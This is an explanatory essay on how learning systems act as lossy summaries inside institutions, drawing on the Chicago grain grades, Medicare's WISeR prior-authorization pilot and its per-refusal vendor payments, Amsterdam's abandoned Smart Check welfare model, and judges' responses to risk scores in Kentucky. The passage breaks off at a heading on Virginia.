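# Machine-learning systems in bureaucracies, markets and democracies

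## What does a learning system change when it enters an institution?

A learning system is software that engineers fit to data instead of programming rule by rule. Examples include programs that score benefit claims for risk, programs that set prices for an online shop, and large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can interpret and produce language. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which many people coordinate, such as a market, a government agency or an election system. Learning systems are now used in all of these, and their effects depend on both the software and the rules, habits and interests already in place.

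One strand of social science research on institutions also fits learning systems rather well. It starts from the fact that nobody can know more than a small part of what happens in a society of millions. Institutions let people act together anyway, largely by replacing most of the detail with a summary short enough to use, such as a price, a category on a form or a count of votes. A learning system also replaces detail with a summary, so an agency or firm that installs one puts a new kind of summary beside an old one or in its place. Much of what changes afterwards depends on how the two summaries differ and who relies on them.

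### Prices, files and votes

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), using tin as his example. If a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the metal becomes scarcer for everyone else and its price rises. Manufacturers who have never heard of the mine then use less tin or switch to something else. Nobody has to gather the facts about mines and uses in one place, which Hayek thought impossible anyway. The political scientist Henry Farrell gives a more recent example in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), where makers of car batteries need to know only what lithium costs, not how miners extract it. The price leaves out nearly everything else, including some things that matter. For example, carbon emissions harm people who have no part in the sale, and the price doesn't reflect that harm unless a government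 taxes the emissions.

Government offices depend on files and categories. Villagers know who "the miller's second son" is, but a tax collector from the capital does not. In *The Trouble with the View from Above*, James C. Scott (2010) described official naming as a guide for a "stranger" who must identify people and places without ambiguity across many localities. Fixed surnames and numbered plots let such a stranger collect taxes and pay pensions. Scott cared most about the drawbacks. In his forestry example, states counted the timber in woodland and missed the food, medicines and other goods that people drew from it.

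Herbert Simon, a political scientist who also helped to found artificial intelligence, asked why organisations need such devices at all. According to *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), his answer was that human minds are small compared with the problems they face. People settle for solutions that are good enough, and an organisation helps by directing each member's attention to one manageable piece. Simon saw no sharp line between an organisation of this kind and a computer. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (Shalizi, 2025) recounts how, in January 1956, he and his colleague Allen Newell wanted to run a program that proved theorems in logic, but their computer was on back order. They wrote the parts of the program on index cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, who proved the theorems by carrying out each step when another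 card called for it.

Government agencies do more than carry out orders from the top, however. Charles Lindblom, another political scientist, argued in 1965 that officials achieve an enormous amount of coordination by mutual adjustment. For example, a roads department postpones resurfacing a street because it hears that the water company will dig it up next spring, without a minister telling either of them to do anything. Lindblom compared coordination to an iceberg, with central planning as the part above the water. Farrell and Shalizi see this as a reason for caution about software meant to transmit a leader's orders without distortion. What looks like distortion is sometimes a local official adapting a general policy to circumstances that nobody at the top understands.

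Democracies also compress information about what voters want. A ballot records a single choice, so the count shows who won but not why. Opinion polls provide some of the missing information, but only on questions that pollsters think to ask, and Farrell doubts that people hold coherent views on many of the subjects covered.

The price, the file and the vote count are all what researchers who study complex systems call coarse-grainings, simplified summaries that make a complex reality manageable at scale. Every coarse-graining is lossy, a term from computing that means it discards some detail for good. A summary that kept everything would be useless, so lossiness is a defect only when the missing detail turns out to matter. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of central banks before 2008, which set policy using a handful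 of economic variables. Those variables looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market, to which the banks paid little attention.

### The Chicago grain grades

Coarse-grainings also create winners and losers, and the losers may struggle to explain what has happened to them. Farrell and Shalizi's example, which involves a very simple summary, comes from the historian William Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis* (1991).

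In the 1840s grain travelled to market in sacks. Each farmer's wheat stayed separate until the final sale, when buyers examined a sample and the price reflected how clean and plump the wheat was. Then the railways began to bring more grain into Chicago than could be handled in sacks. Warehouse owners built steam-powered elevators, tall storehouses in which buckets on a moving belt carried loose grain up into bins. Moving a bushel from rail car to ship this way cost half a cent, less than a tenth of the cost in St. Louis, where labourers hauled sacks on their backs. Half-empty bins wasted money, so the owners wanted to mix different farmers' grain in the same bin. That raised the question of who owned the mixed grain.

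In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, sorted wheat into three categories and set a standard for each. A farmer who delivered spring wheat received a receipt for the same quantity of spring wheat, and it no longer mattered which farm it came from. The categories were too crude at first. Chicago's buyers had already been paying much the same for good and bad wheat. In 1852, for example, four farmers brought sprouted wheat, dirty wheat, wheat deliberately mixed with dirt and chaff, and clean wheat of prime quality, and all four got between 47 and 50 cents a bushel. Farmers had little reason to clean their grain, and eastern merchants learned to distrust grain from Chicago. So from 1857 the Board split spring wheat into several grades. By 1860 it had ten grades of wheat and a staff of inspectors.

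Once distant buyers trusted the grades, a dealer in New York could order five thousand bushels of Chicago No. 2 spring wheat by telegraph without seeing a sample. The grades made a national grain market possible because people far from Chicago could agree on what they were buying.

Under the rules of 1860, a bushel of No. 1 spring wheat weighed more than 59 pounds, a bushel of No. 2 weighed between 56 and 59, and anything lighter was "Rejected". The trouble was that an ounce either side of a cutoff could change the price by ten cents, which gave grain elevator operators a way to profit from mixing grades. In Cronon's example, one farmer delivers 1,000 bushels at 59 pounds, graded No. 2, and another delivers 1,000 bushels at 55 pounds, graded Rejected. The operator mixes the loads and has 2,000 bushels at 57 pounds, all of it No. 2. If No. 2 sells for ten cents a bushel more than Rejected,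 the second load gains $100 in value, which the operator keeps.

The $100 profit from mixing came from the difference between the wheat's grade and its actual quality. The inspector had graded both loads correctly, each farmer had received the going price for his grade, and the buyer got wheat that met the standard. But the first farmer's wheat was better than most No. 2, and the scheme had no category for very good No. 2. Farmers believed that someone had robbed them, and Cronon grants that the theft was hard to define, since no elevator could operate without mixing at least the grain within a grade. There was also plain fraud, such as dishonest scales and forged receipts, which was easy to identify as theft.

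Farrell and Shalizi stress how hard it was for farmers to mobilise against a system that seemed merely technical. In Cronon's longer account, the farmers did mobilise, but when they met at Bloomington in April 1870 they attacked railway monopolies and proposed new canals, and had nothing to offer on the details of grading. The detailed remedies came from the Board of Trade and the Chicago newspapers, which knew the business from inside and feared for the city's reputation. An 1867 law had achieved nothing because it relied on private lawsuits that nobody in the trade dared to bring. The Illinois constitution of 1870, in an article drafted by a Board committee, banned elevators from mixing different grades without permission and made them publish their stocks. The state took over inspection the following year. Cronon's account suggests that the farmers got their reform largely because a well-informed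 and powerful group also opposed the elevator operators.

### How a fitted model summarises

The Board of Trade wrote its grades down, whereas a learning system's categories form as a computer fits a formula to past cases. Engineers collect cases whose outcomes they know and choose a formula with adjustable numbers. The computer then changes those numbers repeatedly until the formula's average error on those cases is as small as possible.

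How engineers measure a model's error affects how it treats rare cases. Suppose an agency wants to predict how many hours of home care applicants need each week. Of 100 past applicants, 95 needed 10 hours and 5, who had a rare condition, needed 30. Nothing on the application form distinguishes the two groups, so the model must predict the same number for everyone. If the engineers measure error in the usual way, by squaring each miss and taking the average, the best prediction is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11 hours, which is one hour too high for the 95 and nineteen hours too low for the 5. If they average the misses without squaring them, the best prediction is 10 hours, and the rare cases have no influence on it.

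A longer form might separate the groups, but the model would then have only five examples of the rare condition, and a pattern in five cases is often due to chance. Statisticians commonly move the estimates for small groups partway towards the estimate for everyone. This usually makes the estimates more accurate on average, but someone who really is unusual gets an estimate that partly reflects other people's data.

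Language models make the same trade-off on a much larger scale. In training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a passage, across an enormous body of text. Shalizi explains that to respond sensibly to a sentence nobody has written before, the model has to treat it as similar to sentences in that text, which means ignoring some of the differences. Farrell and colleagues infer that large models will tend to be most accurate in situations that were common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. This does not imply a limit on how capable a model can become.

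A model may also give no signal that a case is unlike those it was trained on. In a 2019 paper that Farrell and Shalizi quote, Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein contrast models with officials at a government counter. An official who meets a strange case can use it to rethink what the policy means, whereas a fitted model applies the decision boundary it already has, possibly with high confidence.

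So far only the summary has changed, but people respond to summaries. A feedback effect is a change in people's behaviour, caused by a prediction or measure, that changes what the system was measuring. The grain trade had many such effects. Once clean wheat earned a better grade, farmers had a reason to clean it. In June 1868 speculators had bought up so much No. 2 spring wheat that it sold for more than the better No. 1. Desperate traders who had promised to deliver No. 2 bought No. 1 and got it graded down.

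Forecasts can defeat themselves in this way. Cronon describes an Iowa merchant, John Burrows, who in the spring of 1844 turned down 50 cents a bushel for a boatload of potatoes because he had heard that they sold for $2.00 in New Orleans. Other merchants acted on the same expectation, and when Burrows arrived there was no market left. He sold the potatoes for eight cents a bushel, paid in coffee.

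Forecasts can also make themselves true, which is harder to notice. Imagine a lender with 1,000 borrowers in one district, of whom 50 would default at the ordinary interest rate. A new model wrongly predicts 80 defaults. The lender raises the rate to cover the expected losses, and the larger repayments cause another 30 borrowers to default, bringing the total to 80. Anyone who compares the prediction with the record will find that it was exactly right, and when the engineers next refit the model, they will train it on all 80 defaults.

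The speed of such loops depends partly on the cost of retraining. Firms can refit the models behind online advertising cheaply and often, but the largest language models are so expensive to train that developers retrain them infrequently. How much these effects matter across a whole society is much less clear. The complexity scientist Simon DeDeo called the subject entirely open in 2017, and Farrell and Shalizi think it still is.

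### Large models as social technologies

Before the chatbot boom, Richard Danzig (2022), a former US Secretary of the Navy, observed in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that all three reduce reality to narrow inputs (bits, entries on forms, prices) and then find patterns in them. He argued that the most pressing worries about intelligent machines would really be about what bureaucracies and markets did with them. Because these machines keep changing and meet unforeseen situations, he considered testing them before first use insufficient. He suggested supervising them more as an agency supervises junior staff, with probation and audits, and with wider duties or removal depending on the results.

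Farrell and colleagues, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, went further in the journal *Science* in March 2025, arguing that a large model is itself a social and cultural technology, comparable to a market or a bureaucracy, because it reorganises what very many people have written into a form that others can use. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing indirectly on thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data. The comparison doesn't depend on calling any of these systems intelligent. Danzig was content to call markets and bureaucracies artificial intelligences, while Farrell and his co-authors would rather not call the models "intelligent", a choice that belongs to a wider dispute about whether AI systems are agents.

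In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi turned the claim into a research programme. They propose comparing any AI system with the older social technologies around it by asking how each loses information and how each affects power. Their proposal rests on an analogy with a lot of history behind it, and they do not offer it as a tested theory. They acknowledge that a complex description is more likely to be accurate than a simple argument, but often much less useful. The analogy should be judged mainly by whether it directs attention to the right things.

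The comparison between language models and prices is imperfect, partly because a model can answer follow-up questions. It can explain how a national strategy applies to making ball bearings even if no official has written about the subject. A model that works as an AI agent, using software and accounts to carry out tasks over many steps on someone's behalf, is even less like a price. For the people affected, the most important difference is probably that a model's criteria are harder to see. Any Illinois farmer with a scale could check whether his wheat weighed 56 pounds to the bushel, but researchers can so far recover only part of what a large model uses and what it ignores, and some of its internal distinctions may match no human concept. Someone badly served by such a model may therefore find it even harder than the farmers did to say what went wrong.

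### Examining a deployment

Suppose an agency invites comments on a draft regulation, receives 20,000, and asks a language model to summarize them. Three things are worth finding out about this deployment and any other.

The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whose 2024 essay Farrell and Shalizi cite, argues that automated tools are good at grouping comments into broad patterns but bad at spotting the rare, unexpected one. A summary may therefore omit the letter from the only person who has noticed that the regulation will not work. That omission would hardly change the summary's average accuracy, so the agency has to look at errors by type of case. It should also compare the summary with the process it replaced, because overworked staff who skim 20,000 letters miss things too.

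The effect of an omission also depends on who acts on the summary and whether they read the letters. If officials read the summary alongside a good sample of the letters, an omission may do little harm. If the summary goes straight to a minister and nobody opens the originals, the omission is final, even though the software is the same. It also helps to look for anyone in the position of the elevator operator, who handled both the grain and the grades and could profit from differences between them. A lobby group that learns which phrasings survive the summary would be in a similar position.

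Who can contest it is the hardest of the three to settle on paper. The writer of the omitted letter does not know it was left out. To object, that person would need access to the summary, a way to show what it omitted, and an official with the authority to correct it. A formal right to complain may not be enough. Illinois had a warehouse law from 1867, but the grain elevators carried on as before until the state sent in its own inspectors.

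## What happens when a public agency uses a learning system to judge claims?

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, has traditionally decided whether to pay for a treatment after the patient has had it. Private insurers often require prior authorization, which means that a doctor must ask the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, less than 1 percent of traditional Medicare's spending on doctors' services, outpatient care and equipment needed such approval in 2023.

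In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, extended prior authorization to a new group of treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It assigned a private technology company to each state to judge the requests, and encouraged the companies to use AI. The pilot is called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, and should run until the end of 2031. The prior authorization requirement, the software and an unusual way of paying the companies were all introduced together, and much of the argument about WISeR is about which of the three caused what followed.

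The most common treatment on the list is a steroid injection into the spine for back pain. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who for years had driven two and a half hours each way every quarter to get one. In February he made the trip and learned on arrival that he now needed approval. He got the injection about a month later, after ten hours of driving in total.

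### From the doctor to the vendor

In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), CMS cited estimates that waste makes up about a quarter of US health spending, and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. In choosing treatments like this one, CMS looked for those that were costly or common, had published coverage criteria and were rarely urgent. It also preferred to include some that software could approve with little human review.

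The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), which CMS wrote for the companies, describes the procedure. The doctor sends a request with medical records, either directly to the company (the "vendor") or through the regional contractor that normally processes Medicare claims. The vendor checks that the request falls within the pilot, then uses its software and its clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days.

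The vendor can approve a request without a clinician, but a clinician has to review it before the vendor can refuse. In principle, the software saves time on the easy approvals and people handle the hard cases. CMS had reason to expect faster decisions. In *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the notice that created the pilot, it reported that some private Medicare plans could approve requests almost instantly where the criteria were very clear. How much protection the clinician provides depends on how often reviewers overrule the software.

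A doctor who receives a refusal can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a specialist. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment and bill Medicare, which will refuse the claim. Medicare's ordinary appeal rights then apply. But a patient who takes the first refusal as final and goes without treatment has no claim to appeal.

Doctors may also skip the request. The regional contractor then holds the bill while the vendor reviews it, and the doctor has 45 days to send the records. CMS planned to exempt doctors and clinics from making requests, starting in July 2026, if they submit at least ten in an assessment period and get 90 percent of them approved.

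It is unclear how much of this involves a learning system, because CMS let the vendors choose the software and the public knows little about what they chose. Some of it may be ordinary programming that checks a form against written rules. The difference matters to someone challenging a refusal, because a written rule is easier to dispute than a fitted model.

### What a refusal earns

CMS pays the vendors a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. For each refusal that counts, the guide gives a formula:

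payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous twelve months for a visit involving the treatment, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of claims for that treatment that the regional contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare would have saved that money anyway. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a vendor that scores at least 85 out of 100 on CMS's quality measures, 95 percent for a score from 60 to 84, and 90 percent for anything lower.

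Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the contractors previously refused 3 percent of claims. A vendor earns nothing for approving a claim. For refusing one, it then earns $1,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $242.50 if it has a good quality score, or $218.25 if it has the worst score.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, noted in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS instead pays the regional contractors according to what their reviews cost. Medicare already pays one group of auditors a share of what they recover, but those auditors review claims after payment. GAO also found that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the vendors. The regional contractors still formally approve or deny claims, but they must follow the vendors' decisions.

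The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, warned CMS in July 2025 that paying vendors by the volume of denials created a clear risk that patients would lose care they needed. CMS answers this warning in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A clinician reviews every refusal, and the agency audits the vendors' decisions. A vendor can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits, and it bears the cost of the extra reviews. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS argues that a vendor therefore does best by getting the decision right the first time.

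That argument works if doctors persist. Suppose a vendor wrongly refuses 100 of the $1,000 treatments above, and doctors resubmit 60 of those requests and win. The vendor earns nothing on the 60 and has to review them twice, but it collects $242.50 on each of the other 40, or $9,700 in all. Correct decisions would have earned it nothing. Whether wrong refusals are profitable therefore depends on how many doctors give up and how much each review costs, and software that makes reviews cheaper also makes it cheaper to refuse first and reconsider later.

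The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent on its own. A vendor that drops from the top band to the bottom loses a tenth of its income, which it can make up with about 11 percent more refusals that count. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or expel a vendor, but these stronger powers work only if the agency finds out about bad refusals and is willing to act.

The incentive is a problem because 25 percent of the benchmark is a reward for all refusals that stand, including wrong ones that nobody contests. None of this proves that vendors refuse requests improperly, and a reviewer with some reason to say no might correct for doctors' opposite incentive.

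### Refusals, delays and warning letters

Much of what is known about the pilot's first months comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records in March 2026 and has published more than 1,800 pages of them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarised the first batch for the group in September.

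Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. Many requests were pending past the three-day limit, one of them for 83 days. In a March survey about the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, medical staff described patients crying in pain while they waited. EFF concludes that the pilot has caused widespread delays and denials of care.

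The delays are well documented. The refusals are harder to interpret, because a vendor may refuse a request for missing paperwork or on medical grounds, and a total of 20,000 doesn't show how many of the patients qualified. A 50 percent refusal rate could mean that Virtix was too strict, that doctors in Washington had not yet learned what to send, or that many of the treatments were unnecessary.

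But CMS had its own doubts. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. It had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. It questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following the rules. It threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay after the company missed two deadlines for opening its online portal.

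Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed timetable, and said these had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS had announced the pilot only six months before it began. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS had decided not to postpone the start, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

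The letters show that CMS was watching and intervened within weeks, but they do not establish that anyone lost treatment they needed. The most detailed figures on patients come from an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, released by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. Hanson reports that treatments the hospitals used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The survey is small and comes from the state with the most contested vendor, so its results may not hold in the other five states.

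### How much less treatment?

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first measurement of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used a database of more than 300 million patient records, according to *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, from the University of Minnesota. They counted how often traditional Medicare patients received the listed treatments each month from the start of 2024 to June 2026, in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country.

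Treatment rates change for many reasons, so the pilot states have to be compared with other states. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw changes in spinal injections, which fell by 7 percent in the pilot states but rose by 14 percent elsewhere. If the pilot states had followed the others, 100 injections would have become 114. Instead they became 93, which is 18 percent fewer than expected. Neprash and Barnett estimate a reduction of 15 percent for spinal injections and about 20 percent for the other listed treatments combined.

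They also checked some treatments that CMS had planned to include and then left out. If something else had been reducing care in the pilot states, it should have reduced these as well. They found no statistically significant change, but the raw figures fell 2 percent in the pilot states and rose 5 percent elsewhere. Another cause may therefore account for part of the drop in the listed treatments, though probably not most of it.

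The drop in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to about 9 percent in the second, while the drop in the other treatments went from 21 to 18 percent. Barnett, who is also a physician, suggested in Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting rapidly. If so, the pilot could add a lot of paperwork while changing little about who gets treated. Delays may also explain some of the pattern, since moving an injection from March to May lowers the first quarter's count and raises the second's.

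The study has other limits. It covers only six months of a six-year pilot. The database includes only medical providers whose records feed into it, and small pain clinics may differ from large hospitals. Above all, Neprash and Barnett could see that patients received fewer treatments but not whether they needed the ones they missed. Whether a 15 percent drop is good news depends on whether the missing injections would have helped. The figure also combines patients whom a vendor refused, patients who were still waiting, and patients whose doctors never asked.

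### Was it the AI?

The study measures the combined effect of the software, the approval requirement and the pay rule. It can't separate their individual effects because no state received one without the others.

Older evidence suggests that the approval requirement could have caused most of this by itself, because having to ask discourages some requests regardless of who or what reviews them. Traditional Medicare already required prior authorization for a few hospital outpatient treatments, including eyelid surgery and vein procedures, with its regional contractors reviewing the requests. CMS says in its request for applications that this helped to reduce spending on them. Medicare paid $51 million for these treatments in the last six months of 2019 and $35 million in the same months of 2023, a fall of 31 percent. This simple before-and-after comparison spans the pandemic, so it deserves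 less weight than the *JAMA* study. Still, the fall was large, and it happened without technology vendors or reviewers paid a share of the savings.

If Innovaccer did approve everything automatically in Ohio for a while, doctors there faced the paperwork and the waiting but no refusals on medical grounds. Comparing Ohio with the other five states over those weeks might give a rough idea of how much treatment is never given simply because people have to ask for approval.

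A proper answer requires an experiment. CMS could randomly assign clinics to four groups, each differing from the one before it in a single respect.

| Group | Approval needed in advance | Reviewer's tools | Reviewer's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | None |
| B | Yes | Staff only | Cost of reviews |
| C | Yes | Staff and software | Cost of reviews |
| D | Yes | Staff and software | Share of savings |

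Comparing groups A and B would show the effect of prior authorization, comparing B and C would show the effect of adding the software, and comparing C and D would show the effect of the pay rule. Independent clinicians would also have to judge a sample of requests from each group, without knowing the outcome, to find out whether the decisions were good. Without their judgments, fewer treatments in group D would be little evidence of whether decisions had improved or worsened.

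Records that CMS already holds would allow a cheaper test. The formula pays a vendor ten times as much for refusing a $10,000 treatment as a $1,000 one, so if pay influences decisions, wrong refusals should be more common among expensive treatments. If they are equally common at all prices, the software or the rushed launch would be a more likely explanation.

On present evidence, prior authorization itself probably explains most of the drop in treatment, and a rushed start explains many of the delays. There is good reason to suspect the pay rule, but nobody has yet measured its effect. The same is true of the AI, although most of the headlines mention it.

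### The Senate votes

Congress took up the pilot before any of these results existed. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can cancel them through a special procedure. The health department, which includes CMS, had not submitted the WISeR notice. It regarded the notice as guidance and said the pilot left Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged. GAO disagreed in May 2026, reasoning that a new decision-maker with new tools and a new form of pay could change which claims succeed even if the written criteria stay the same. It did not try to predict whether that would happen.

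GAO's decision opened the way for a vote on repeal. On July 16 the Senate defeated the attempt 46 to 50, along party lines (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). But some Republicans also opposed the pilot. In June the Republican-led House appropriations committee had approved a bill that would have barred federal spending on it. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead, which expires on December 11, 2026, left WISeR running.

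The scope of the pilot could also change. In April CMS postponed two of the planned treatments, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. But a June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. CMS chose the first treatments partly because patients could safely wait for them, a reason that would not apply to air ambulances.

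### Why most flagged claims can be sound

WISeR reviews every request for the listed treatments. Many agencies instead use a model to choose which claims to examine more closely, and this approach has an arithmetic problem.

When few claims are improper, a model that seems fairly good can still flag mostly proper ones. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 3 percent, or 300, are improper. Its model catches 80 percent of the improper claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of the proper ones. It therefore flags 240 improper claims and 970 of the 9,700 proper ones, or 1,210 in total. About 80 percent of the flagged claims come from people who have done nothing wrong.

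The cause is the base rate, the share of improper claims among all claims. Proper claims so outnumber improper ones that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the improper claims do. If 30 percent of claims were improper, the same model would flag 2,400 improper claims and 700 proper ones, and 77 percent of its flags would be right. An agency that tests its model on past cases with a lot of fraud will therefore overestimate how often its flags will be right for ordinary applicants.

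A model like this can still be useful. Picking 1,210 claims at random would turn up only about 36 improper ones, so investigators who follow the model find more than six times as many. The harm from false alarms depends on what the agency does after a flag. If an official spends ten minutes checking a document, 970 false alarms are tolerable. If the agency stops payments while it investigates, 970 people lose income they are entitled to. Lowering the false alarm rate does more good than catching more improper claims. If the rate were 1 percent instead of 10, the model would wrongly flag 97 people, and 71 percent of its flags would be right.

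### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam took unusual care in trying to build Smart Check, a learning system that picked out welfare applications for further investigation. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in June 2025, in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city hoped the system would find more applications with errors or fraud, flag fewer honest applicants, and treat groups of applicants more equally than caseworkers did.

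The developers trained the model on past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's background. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city sought advice from outside experts and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which came to oppose the whole project.

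The developers' tests found that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, even though nationality had been left out. The developers then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and the gap largely closed in their tests.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on real applications, and the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, and was no better at choosing those who warranted it. A correction that balances the errors among past cases may fail on new applicants if they differ from the old ones, and nobody can be sure whether it will until the model is used on them.

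The city dropped Smart Check in November 2023 and left the decisions to its caseworkers. Their choices may be biased too, so dropping the model did not necessarily make the process fair. But because Amsterdam had decided beforehand what the model needed to achieve, and had compared it with the caseworkers it was meant to help, the city could tell that the model had failed while the experiment was still small. CMS, by contrast, began in six states at once, although one vendor had told the agency that its software was unfinished.

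## Do officials follow the machine's advice?

Amsterdam left its welfare decisions to caseworkers, and in WISeR a clinician must review every refusal. Both rely on front-line officials, the public employees who apply general rules to individual cases. These officials have some discretion because no rule covers every situation. A caseworker decides whether an applicant had a good reason for sending a form late, and a judge decides whether to release someone arrested the night before.

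Officials who are given an algorithm's score may defer to it when it is wrong. They may also overrule it when it is right, and do so more often for some groups of people than for others. Laws that require a person to review automated decisions are meant to prevent undue deference, but they still let officials overrule scores selectively.

The best evidence comes from American criminal courts, where researchers have compared decisions before and after judges received risk scores. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until trial. The judge usually chooses between release on a promise to return and cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit with the court to get out. These hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025). A risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit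 a new crime.

Risk scores look promising on past data. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), by the law professor Megan Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, cites a 2018 simulation suggesting that crime could fall by up to 24 percent, with no increase in the jail population, if an algorithm decided whom to detain before trial. The simulation treated the algorithm's choice as final, but in real courts the judge decides. If judges accept a score only when they already agree with it, even a perfect score would not change their decisions.

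Most of these tools are far simpler than a chatbot. Statisticians study past cases to see which facts correlate with reoffending and assign points to each fact, and officials add up the points. Statisticians built Virginia's scale this way, as well as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in Wisconsin and Utah have tested. Both were fitted to data, but the points stay the same until someone revises the scale, as Virginia did in 2013. Kentucky's tool was also a list of questions with points for the answers. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) contrasts such scales with COMPAS, a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. Complexity may add little, since Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which scales with two inputs predicted as well as COMPAS.

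### Kentucky's recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011 the state began requiring judges to consider the score. It also recommended that they not demand cash bail from defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could still demand it.

In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson, who had measured the change in a 2018 study, told The Intercept (2020). According to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by 4. This is smaller than the 13-point change, probably because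 some defendants excused from bail would otherwise have paid it and gone free.

Albright used the same reform to test whether judges responded to the score or to the recommendation. Judges could already see risk levels before June 2011, and the method of calculating them stayed the same. High-risk defendants got no lenient recommendation, so they served as the comparison group. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50 percent relative to that group. Some of the rise may have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law required them to look. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

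Albright argues that a recommendation matters even to judges who already have the prediction, because a judge who followed official advice can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. This explanation is supported by the cases of people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. The score gave judges no new information about them, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points. An official may therefore follow advice because it is safe, without being convinced by it. In Kentucky that favoured release, but advice to refuse a benefit would presumably give the same protection to an official who refused it.

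Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. A test of the score alone would have missed this difference, because the score treated the two groups alike and the judges' decisions came afterwards. Judges see details that a score leaves out, so a gap between people with equal scores does not prove prejudice. But Albright found that the gap widened when judges began receiving the recommendations, which a constant difference between the cases would not explain.

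### Virginia's checkbox

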